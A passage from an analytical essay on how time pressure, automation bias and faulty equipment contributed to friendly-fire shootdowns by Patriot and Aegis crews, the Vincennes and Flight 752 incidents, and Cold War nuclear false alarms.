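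Central Command said the staff had to act quickly, but its quoted findings, unlike the British inquiry's, give no number of seconds. The best public figure covers only the end of the engagement. White's father told reporters that the missiles hit less than 10 seconds after his son radioed that he had seen the launches. The director had only that long to abort the interceptors. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer to take hold of a steering wheel, and the director would have had to notice a launch he had not meant to order, realise that the missile track was false, decide to stop the engagement and get the abort command through.

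An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The standby arrangement had changed which human decision fired the missiles, but this was not clear to everyone. In ordinary use, "ready" prepares a launcher and a separate decision fires it. With the software waiting in automatic mode, making a launcher ready became the decision to fire. The director still controlled when the missiles launched, but did not realise that making the launchers ready would fire them.

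### What the 18 per cent means

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. Other counts differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | Count | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | 2 of 11 engagements | Shots at aircraft as a share of all US engagements |
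| Defense Science Board | 9 missiles engaged, 3 friendly-fire incidents | Same nine missiles, with eight successes and one probable success |
| *Patriot = H.A.L.?* | 3 of 12 uses | Apparently adds a case in which Patriot did not fire |
| NBC News | At least 10 of 17 missiles downed | Counts only missiles fired at Kuwait, and includes one more success than later reviews |
| Arms Control Association | 9 of at least 23 missiles engaged | Share of Iraqi missiles that Patriot tried to stop |

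The third incident counted by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, happened two days after the Tornado was shot down. An American F-16 pilot believed that a Patriot radar had targeted him and fired at it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article based on a CBS *60 Minutes* report, seems to count this as a Patriot attack, which raises the friendly-fire rate to 25 per cent. The Arms Control Association used an Army command's history of the war, in which four of the 14 missiles that Patriot did not engage were out of range and one exploded after launch. If NBC's tenth missile were real, the rate would still be 17 per cent.

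The 18 per cent is the share of Patriot's engagements that went wrong. The chance that it would shoot at a given friendly aircraft was tiny. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. Those two made up 18 per cent of its engagements because it had only nine enemy missiles to engage.

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. It also noted that some 60 batteries might have observed the same aircraft, creating millions of chances for a mistake. Threats were far rarer than in the earlier example of 10 hostile tracks in 1,000, so a few more seconds to question each alarm would have been even more valuable.

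### Hawley's diagnosis

General Vane asked Hawley's team to explain how such shootdowns had become almost inevitable in the Army. The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. They traced the problem to years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, and did not put most of the blame on the crews.

Part of the problem was automation bias, or undue trust in an automated system, which the Army had taught its crews. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. Success against Scuds in 1991 had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question".

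Training made matters worse by rewarding crews for completing routine drills rather than for working out what an odd track might be. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. The Tornado shootdown fits this argument well, since the crew probably had to approve the shot and accepted what the machine showed them.

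The design also gave operators few points at which to intervene. Automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, and crews could do little to adjust the software's logic during an engagement. This is probably why commanders used the launchers to get their second look.

Hawley was not a neutral investigator, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. But the Defense Science Board separately criticised the largely automatic operation and wanted operators to have more control, and the British inquiry criticised the same habits of firing early and trusting the system. Hawley also reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in trials of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

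His diagnosis differs from Hill and Gerras's prediction that people will lose control because too many decisions arrive. In 2003, the whole Patriot force engaged nine missiles in 30 days, so a long queue of decisions cannot explain the errors. The crews had too little practice with unusual tracks, and they treated the few alarms they got as if a heavy attack were under way.

### When the machine has to fire first

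Hawley would keep automatic fire because he thinks crews clearly need it against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who insist on approving each shot could fall behind, and so could supervisors who distrust the system and keep interrupting it.

Bertuccelli's slides give 20 seconds for detecting a launch, 10 to 60 for checking the track, and 20 for choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor. These figures are a student's approximations, not measurements. If ten missiles arrive at once and the crew has two minutes to check them all, it has 12 seconds for each, close to the 10-second minimum for checking a track. In the first four days of the 2026 war, the United Arab Emirates alone detected about 20 times as many ballistic missiles as Patriot engaged in the entire 2003 invasion.

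Whether a battery should fire by default depends on the threat. When there are 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, it should hold fire unless someone approves, but under a barrage it may have to fire unless someone objects. It is hard to switch defaults in time and to make sure that every crew knows which one is in force.

### Taking the decision away from the crews

After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. The default was now to hold fire, and the person who could override it was no longer at the battery.

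This removed the risk that a crew would shoot down another aircraft on its own judgement, but it used up time needed against ballistic missiles. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile, and 50 to 100 seconds for detection, checking and launch preparation. A three-minute flight therefore leaves 80 to 130 seconds for both a conversation with the controller and the interceptor's flight. That might be enough for one missile if the radio link is clear and the controller is attentive, but probably not for several at once, or through a relay like the one the Tornado's battery depended on.

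Hawley thinks there is often too little time to follow such a rule and that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. This did no harm in 2003 because no more Iraqi missiles came within Patriot's reach. Patriot also did not fire again, so the lack of further friendly fire is only weak evidence that the rule was right. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

The Army also tried less drastic remedies. A 2003 briefing recommended manual operation and better communications, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). This gives commanders the second look they had wanted from keeping launchers on standby, and an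 order to ready the launchers no longer authorizes them to fire.

Training changed less. Crews now practise with cases like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's labels, but Hawley found that the Army had not made the courses much longer. It also kept moving operators to new jobs before they became expert. Weapon Safe therefore ensures that a person responds, but that person may lack the skill to respond well.

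### The Navy's version

The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, which tracks air threats and guides missiles from warships. Kahn and colleagues at CSET compared how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. The table adds what happens in each setting if no operator acts.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis | If no operator acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks by hand | The crew assigns each identity | The crew assigns each identity | The track has no confirmed identity |
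| Identifying tracks automatically | One automatic mode | Three sets of rules, which the crew can switch on separately or together | The machine applies its own label |
| Semi-automatic engagement | The system ranks threats for the crew to engage | The system alerts the crew to threats | Nothing fires |
| Automatic engagement | The system fires at threats that fit its settings | The system fires at threats that fit its settings | The weapon fires |

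Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things, but the Army and Navy taught their crews to treat them differently. The Army tended to trust the system's judgement. The Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when the software could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty. An Aegis crew can also automate one part of identification without automating the rest, so Aegis has more of the intermediate settings that Hawley found lacking in Patriot.

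The comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because ships and land batteries face different threats and both services have had too few shootdowns to compare rates meaningfully. Kahn and colleagues point out that the Navy's scepticism can also be dangerous, since the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, rejected correct data.

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg also failed to stop a mistaken engagement in time and shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both aviators ejected safely. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a voice on the radio telling the ship to "stop shooting at us". Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, longer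 than an Al Samoud missile's entire flight.

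## Three shootdowns and how much of each was a shortage of time

If almost five minutes passed without anyone ordering the Gettysburg to stop firing, a shortage of time is unlikely to have been the only problem. Official inquiries into three shootdowns, including the one by the Gettysburg, give enough detail to assess how much time mattered. A shortage of time caused a shootdown to the extent that the same people, with the same equipment, would have held fire if they had had more time. In all three cases a person chose to fire, rather than a weapon firing because nobody answered.

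### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could compare the data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered.

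The Vincennes was already firing at small Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian military, and the airliner's normal route to Dubai took it towards the ship. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time (UTC) | Airliner's distance and altitude | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, just after take-off | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
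| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew radios its first warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer suggests it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
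| 06:53 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The captain fires two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the impact. Captain William Rogers learned of a possible threat only 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft closed to 10 miles.

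Rogers needed to fire at about that distance to leave room for another shot and to stay out of reach of Maverick missiles. But a fighter carrying only bombs would have had to come within 2 miles to attack, which would have taken another 75 seconds at the airliner's speed. His deadline therefore depended on what he believed about the aircraft and its weapons. Similarly, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 faced a deadline because the plane had been mislabeled as a missile.

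The F-14 report came from a mistake with the transponder equipment. Iranian F-14s used a military code that the ship's crew knew, while the airliner sent only a civilian one. The operator selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his equipment did not follow it. He was still sending queries to the area around the airport, where a parked military aircraft probably replied. The military code appeared only briefly, but several people were convinced from then on that they were tracking an F-14.

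The reports of a descent were also wrong, because the recordings show a steady climb. Fogarty thought the sailor who gave most of these reports may have read out the shrinking distance and been misheard, or mixed up two numbers on his display. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it.

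Anyone who looked at the right display could have corrected the altitude within seconds. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had such a display in front of him but passed the reports on without checking them. He later said he had "reacted to people" he knew and trusted. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting correct data, but the two officers who mattered most seem never to have looked at it.

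Rogers was short of time partly because several tasks competed for the same few minutes, as in the queueing examples. He was also watching the boats and dealing with a jammed gun, while the adviser was also responsible for reporting both battles to headquarters by radio. The ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks, and the large screens Rogers relied on could not show altitude.

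Extra time alone did not help. Rogers gained about a minute and a half by holding fire at 20 miles, and during that time his crew gave him the false reports of a descent. More than nine hours later, the ship's written report still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also told the public at first that the aircraft had been diving. The data recordings later showed that these accounts were wrong.

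The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft for about six minutes. The captain judged it no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and gave off no fighter radar signals. Two of his crew thought it was a regular flight carrying pilgrims. But the Sides was not in a gun battle, and its captain risked less by waiting.

The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and censured the air-defence adviser. Crowe doubted that it had been decisive and recommended cancelling the censure, and the defense secretary cancelled it. Crowe listed the "compression of time" among six problems that Rogers could not control. Crowe also thought that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been "unidentified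 assumed hostile".

That default was a major cause of the shootdown. Crowe argued that Rogers could treat the aircraft as part of the Iranian attack "until proved otherwise", so anything the crew could not resolve in time counted in favour of firing, including the pilot's silence. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

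### What the Navy learned about stress

The shootdown led the US Navy to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes tests in which experienced officers defended a simulated ship. Some confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Others kept their first judgement of a track throughout the exercise, whatever they learned later.

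The errors on the Vincennes were not peculiar to one crew, because other experienced officers made them in a simulator, without guns firing or lives at risk. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most of the mistakes were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures. They blame many of the omissions on an extremely heavy workload, although the researchers had deliberately designed the exercises to be overloaded and ambiguous.

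The programme's engineers built prototype displays for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the fight. One display drew each track's altitude and distance over time, so the officers didn't have to remember whether it had been climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against calling a track a threat, along with the assumptions behind that judgement. A third showed the earliest and latest moments for each response to work, so the captain could see how much time was left before having to act. The software prompted the officers but left the decisions to them.

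Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams, each of which did two exercises with it and two without. With the prototype, the teams identified more of the critical tracks in the early and middle stages, but not in the late stage. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they exchanged fewer messages.

These results suggest that better displays can give a crew more usable time without changing the deadline. But Morrison and colleagues do not report how many shots were taken at friendly or neutral aircraft, so the experiment did not show that the displays would have saved the airliner. The officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding such mistakes, which is encouraging but only their opinion.

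Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that training and the displays had each improved performance under stress in earlier TADMUS experiments. In the training they describe, teams practised exchanging information and reviewed their own mistakes after each exercise. Researchers were testing the displays and the training together in 1999, but only four teams had finished by then.

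Some critics thought the Navy focused too narrowly on stress. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* reproduces a summary of a 1992 thesis that looks for the causes in the organisation and the circumstances instead. Some of the inquiry's findings support this view. The Vincennes left for the Gulf at short notice and missed part of its usual training, and the officer coordinating its air defence had not finished qualifying for the job. American ships in the Gulf received airline schedules only five days before the shootdown. Still, Fogarty judged the ship adequately trained.

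### Flight 752 over Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit was a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries a radar and short-range missiles. Iran had just fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops and expected retaliation.

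Iran's explanation begins with a misaligned radar. According to Janes, Iran's July 2020 report found that the crew had moved the vehicle without realigning the radar to north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the airport to the southeast but appeared to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

The airliner began its take-off run at 06:11 local time, according to FlightGlobal. The Tor crew tried to report a possible threat to its coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but Iran says the message did not get through. The first launch was at 06:14:41 local time (02:44:41 UTC), according to the Iranian report quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*. The operator fired again 30 seconds later because the target was still on its course, according to Rappler. The second launch came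 less than five minutes after the take-off run began.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said on television three days after the shootdown that the operator had had ten seconds to decide. Even if this is accurate, it does not explain the launch, because the Iranian report states that operators who cannot reach the centre and receive no order "are not authorised to fire". Under that rule, an operator who ran out of time should not have fired. Following the rule meant accepting the risk that a real missile might get through while an operator waited for an answer.

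Canada's Forensic Team thinks the unit may not have been following the rule that morning. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team argues that Iran's account concentrates on the operator and leaves out failures by his superiors. Iran had put its air defences on their highest alert, and the team thinks commanders had probably passed the authority to fire down to a lower level. If so, the operator may have believed he was allowed to shoot without a reply.

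The two countries' reports also differ on what the superiors should have noticed. The Canadian team puts the misalignment at 105 degrees. It thinks the error probably went uncorrected for six hours and that the unit's immediate command should have spotted it. The Prime Minister of Canada said that four other airliners had taken off immediately before Flight 752. If the Tor's radar tracked them, they should also have seemed to come from the wrong direction, giving the crew several chances to notice the error. The Canadian team thinks the crew very likely contacted its superiors several times about earlier flights, so the link may have worked until shortly before the shootdown.

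Neither side has shown why the crucial call failed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) accepts Iran's account of the misalignment as plausible but says Iran provided no evidence for it. Iran did not explain how the error arose, how well the operator was trained or why the required communication did not happen. Its investigators argued that military activities fell outside the scope of a civil accident inquiry. Both countries have a stake in the outcome, since Iran's forces fired the missiles and many of the victims had ties to Canada.

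The reports also leave the second missile's timing unclear. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, Iran's final report says the second missile exploded 12 seconds after the first and probably did not affect the aircraft. If the launches were 30 seconds apart, the second missile's flight must have been about 18 seconds shorter than the first's, which neither of these accounts explains. Missile experts told Canada's Forensic Team that the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight by switching off its radar guidance, so he may have had a few seconds to correct his mistake after firing.

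More time would have helped mainly if the operator had used it to reach someone with better information. A centre that coordinated civil and military flights was already receiving civilian radar data, and the military had the airliner's flight plan. *Command and Control Failures*, part of the Canadian report, notes that Iran has not shown whether any of this information reached the Tor unit. Without it, the airliner would still have appeared to the operator to be coming from the wrong direction. But Iran's investigators concluded that he could still have recognised it as an airliner, which suggests that a longer look might have saved it.

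### USS Gettysburg

The crew of the Gettysburg was expecting missiles when it fired at two US Navy jets in December 2024, just as the crews of the Vincennes and the Tor had expected an attack. The ship was guarding the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American jets had bombed Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. The carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

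The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. According to Marine Corps Times, the Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still returning, and the crew had them marked as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The captain took them for cruise missiles, and between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC the ship fired a missile at each. One jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

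Several systems that should have identified the jets were unreliable. Link 16, the radio network American forces use to share aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Both Link 16 and the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been getting worse for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF system was not working. They could therefore mistake the lack of a friendly signal for evidence that the jets were hostile.

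The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. The jets may therefore have seemed to appear suddenly on a path towards the ships, as a missile would, although the investigators' published findings do not establish this.

It is not clear how long the captain had to decide. A real cruise missile flying just above the sea might have left him about a minute, as in the earlier example, so he had reason to hurry once he believed one was coming. More time to watch the jets might have shown that they were slowing down to land. But more time spent waiting for an IFF signal might not have helped, because the broken equipment could have kept misleading him.

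The crew had most of its useful time before the jets appeared. It could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air, and the sailors who knew about the IFF faults could have told the people on watch. Training could have started even earlier. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's attack. An official on the group's staff told investigators that the group had not had time to practise together, find out what failed and try something else.

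A shortage of time is a weaker explanation for what happened in the five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The carrier group's military lawyer noticed that a supposed enemy missile had a friendly marking before the radio call to stop shooting. The War Zone adds that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship launched both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch. But if the crew had kept firing, the group would have had several minutes to prevent further shots.

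The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. It later found the IFF fault on other ships, and by the time it released the report it had spent more than $55 million correcting problems with Aegis. It also introduced 15 training initiatives. The public version of the report leaves out many of the conclusions, so outsiders cannot fully check how the investigators divided the blame between the captain, his crew and their equipment.

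### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti forces shot down on 2 March 2026 may eventually provide another comparison. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published an inquiry's findings. Early press reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was involved do not establish how long its pilot had, what identification signals he received or whether anyone had cleared him to fire. The loss of three aircraft suggests that the mistake went beyond a single hurried shot. But to tell whether anyone had time to stop, investigators would need to know how far apart the shots were and whether one person fired them all.

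### Weighing the causes

| | Vincennes | Flight 752 | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About seven minutes from detection, of which the captain had less than four | Ten seconds, according to an Iranian commander | Not published; perhaps a minute against a real cruise missile |
| Time used | Nearly all of it | Less than four minutes from the start of take-off to the first launch | Two launches within about a minute; almost five minutes without an order to stop |
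| Contrary information at hand | A steady climb, a civilian transponder code and one officer's suggestion of an airliner | Civilian radar data and a flight plan, though perhaps not at the missile unit | A friendly marking and a radio call, both after firing began |
| State of equipment | Working, but the main screens could not show altitude | Radar misaligned by more than 100 degrees and no contact with the centre | Faulty IFF, an unreliable data link and reduced radar coverage |
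| Expectation of attack | A gun battle under way and warnings of more attacks | Retaliation expected after Iran's missile strike | Real missiles and drones that night |

Time pressure probably mattered most on the Vincennes. If Rogers and his adviser had had two quiet minutes, one of them might well have looked at the altitude. At 10 miles, the airliner was about a minute and a half from passing over the ship, which would have shown that it was harmless. Rogers could not safely wait for that if the aircraft was a fighter, but he did have the few seconds needed to check its altitude. His crew needed someone free to check it more than they needed extra time to decide.

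Time pressure seems to have mattered least in Tehran, if Iran's account of its own rules is right. Those rules told the operator to hold fire if nobody answered, and he fired. The misalignment had probably lasted for hours before the airliner took off, so there was time to correct it. If commanders had let the crew fire without approval, the short deadline matters more, but so does the commanders' decision to impose it next to an open international airport.

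The Gettysburg case falls between these two. The captain may have had very little time before the first shot, but he had to guess because of faults that had persisted for weeks. Repairing the IFF equipment, or telling the watch that it was broken, would probably have helped more than another minute to watch the unidentified track.

People in all three cases expected an attack, which influenced how they read incomplete evidence. The expectation had some basis. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, 125 of them Iranian military aircraft and only two of them airliners. But these figures may have exaggerated the danger, because crews had no reason to challenge an airliner they had already recognised. The Gettysburg's crew faced a real missile threat. A crew that expects an attack needs stronger evidence to change its mind,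 and a short deadline makes that evidence harder to find.

There is less evidence that fatigue was a major cause. The medical specialists who studied the Vincennes crew named fatigue and combat stress but could not separate the two. Weeks of operations may also have tired the crew of the Gettysburg, though the published findings emphasize training and equipment more. Iran has released too little about the Tor's operator for anyone to judge his training or fatigue.

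The cases also share a bias, because governments investigate crews who shoot down the wrong aircraft far more thoroughly than crews who hold fire. If many crews face the same deadlines and decide correctly, short deadlines may be less dangerous than these cases suggest. The crew of the Sides is a rare example of one that held fire and still appears in an inquiry, but one case is too few to estimate how often crews succeed.

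In 1988 the US Navy's leaders excused Rogers partly because he had so little time. In 2025 the investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain, although he may have had even less, because they thought he could have understood and reduced the faults in his equipment and the weaknesses in his crew before he had to decide whether to fire.

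## Nuclear false alarms and the value of a few minutes

Official inquiries rarely examine crews who hold fire, but nuclear false alarms are a partial exception. Declassified American records document some of them minute by minute, from the first warning until officers agreed that no missiles were coming. These records show how people used a few minutes when a mistake could have started a nuclear war.

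### How half an hour becomes a few minutes

A land-based missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force launch officer, reconstructed how the American command system would use that time. The table follows his reconstruction.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
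| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4 to 9 | Staff alert the president and connect advisers to a conference call |
| 9 to 10 | The commander of US nuclear forces describes the threat and the possible responses |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides, while radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17 to 20 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order |
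| 20 to 22 | Launch crews verify the order and prepare their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president gets about seven of the 30 minutes. If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to use that evidence. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options. These figures are all estimates, because no American president has had to make this decision.

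The deadline at minute 17 comes from a policy as well as from the missiles' speed. The policy is to keep the option of launch under attack, which means launching American land-based missiles before Russian warheads can destroy them in their silos. This takes about ten minutes after the president decides. A president willing to lose those missiles could wait much longer, because submarines at sea would probably survive. In Blair's timeline, the submarines start firing at minute 35 or later, after the first warheads have exploded.

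At Congress's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the time pressure on a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that the president can always choose to wait and that American policy is not to rely on launching on warning. They think the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack on US nuclear forces that seemed likely to succeed. They still recommend keeping the option to launch on warning, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack.

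Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would leave much less time. By the earlier flight-time estimate, a ballistic missile launched from 2,000 km away arrives in less than 11 minutes. In Blair's timeline, the president would only just have heard the options by then. Such a missile could hit Washington before others reached the silos, and Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. A president might therefore feel pressure to decide before being killed, even if most of the weapons would survive.

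### The test data of 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed what looked like a mass Soviet missile attack because test data simulating one had entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened next in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

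NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. The staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, and they began alerting other commands. But some satellites and radars sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers at both places noticed signs that the attack could not be real. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles.

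Brown wrote that officers on a conference call judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation says it took eight. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off without the president on board.

Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the forces' alert level, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better access to the records, though he also had reason to reassure the president. The popular story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake is also doubtful. The National Security Archive describes test software whose output somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged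 that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

### The computer chip of 1980

The next summer's alarms lasted longer, although officers disbelieved them almost at once. On his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the timings from several official documents.

At about 2:25 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down. Then the same screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 from submarines.

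*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives three reasons why officers rejected the warnings within minutes: the sensors showed no missiles, the reported missile numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Investigators blamed a faulty chip in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending a message with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no display of the messages they were sending.

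Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes. NORAD judged the data false at 2:40, but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a more senior conference, which led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. Hart and Goldwater say the second conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and asks why the officers could not have ended it much earlier. He thinks they kept following their checklists after they had stopped believing the screens.

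The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their bombers, although NORAD formally rejected the warning about three and a half minutes after it appeared. Strategic Air Command then changed its instructions to require the duty officer, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

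The chip does not fully explain the false alarm. Brown reported that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Podvig notes that some screens showed 6 or 9,000 missiles, numbers that cannot be written with only twos and zeros.

It is also unclear which alarm led to a telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles and then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, but he waited for confirmation before calling the president. A minute before he planned to make that call, Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to 1979, while Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour and the figure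 of 2,200 fit the 1980 fault better, but the figure of 250 does not.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

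Petrov later said he judged the alarm false mainly because the United States would have attacked with far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radars showed nothing unusual. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, because the radars could not have detected the missiles until several minutes after launch.

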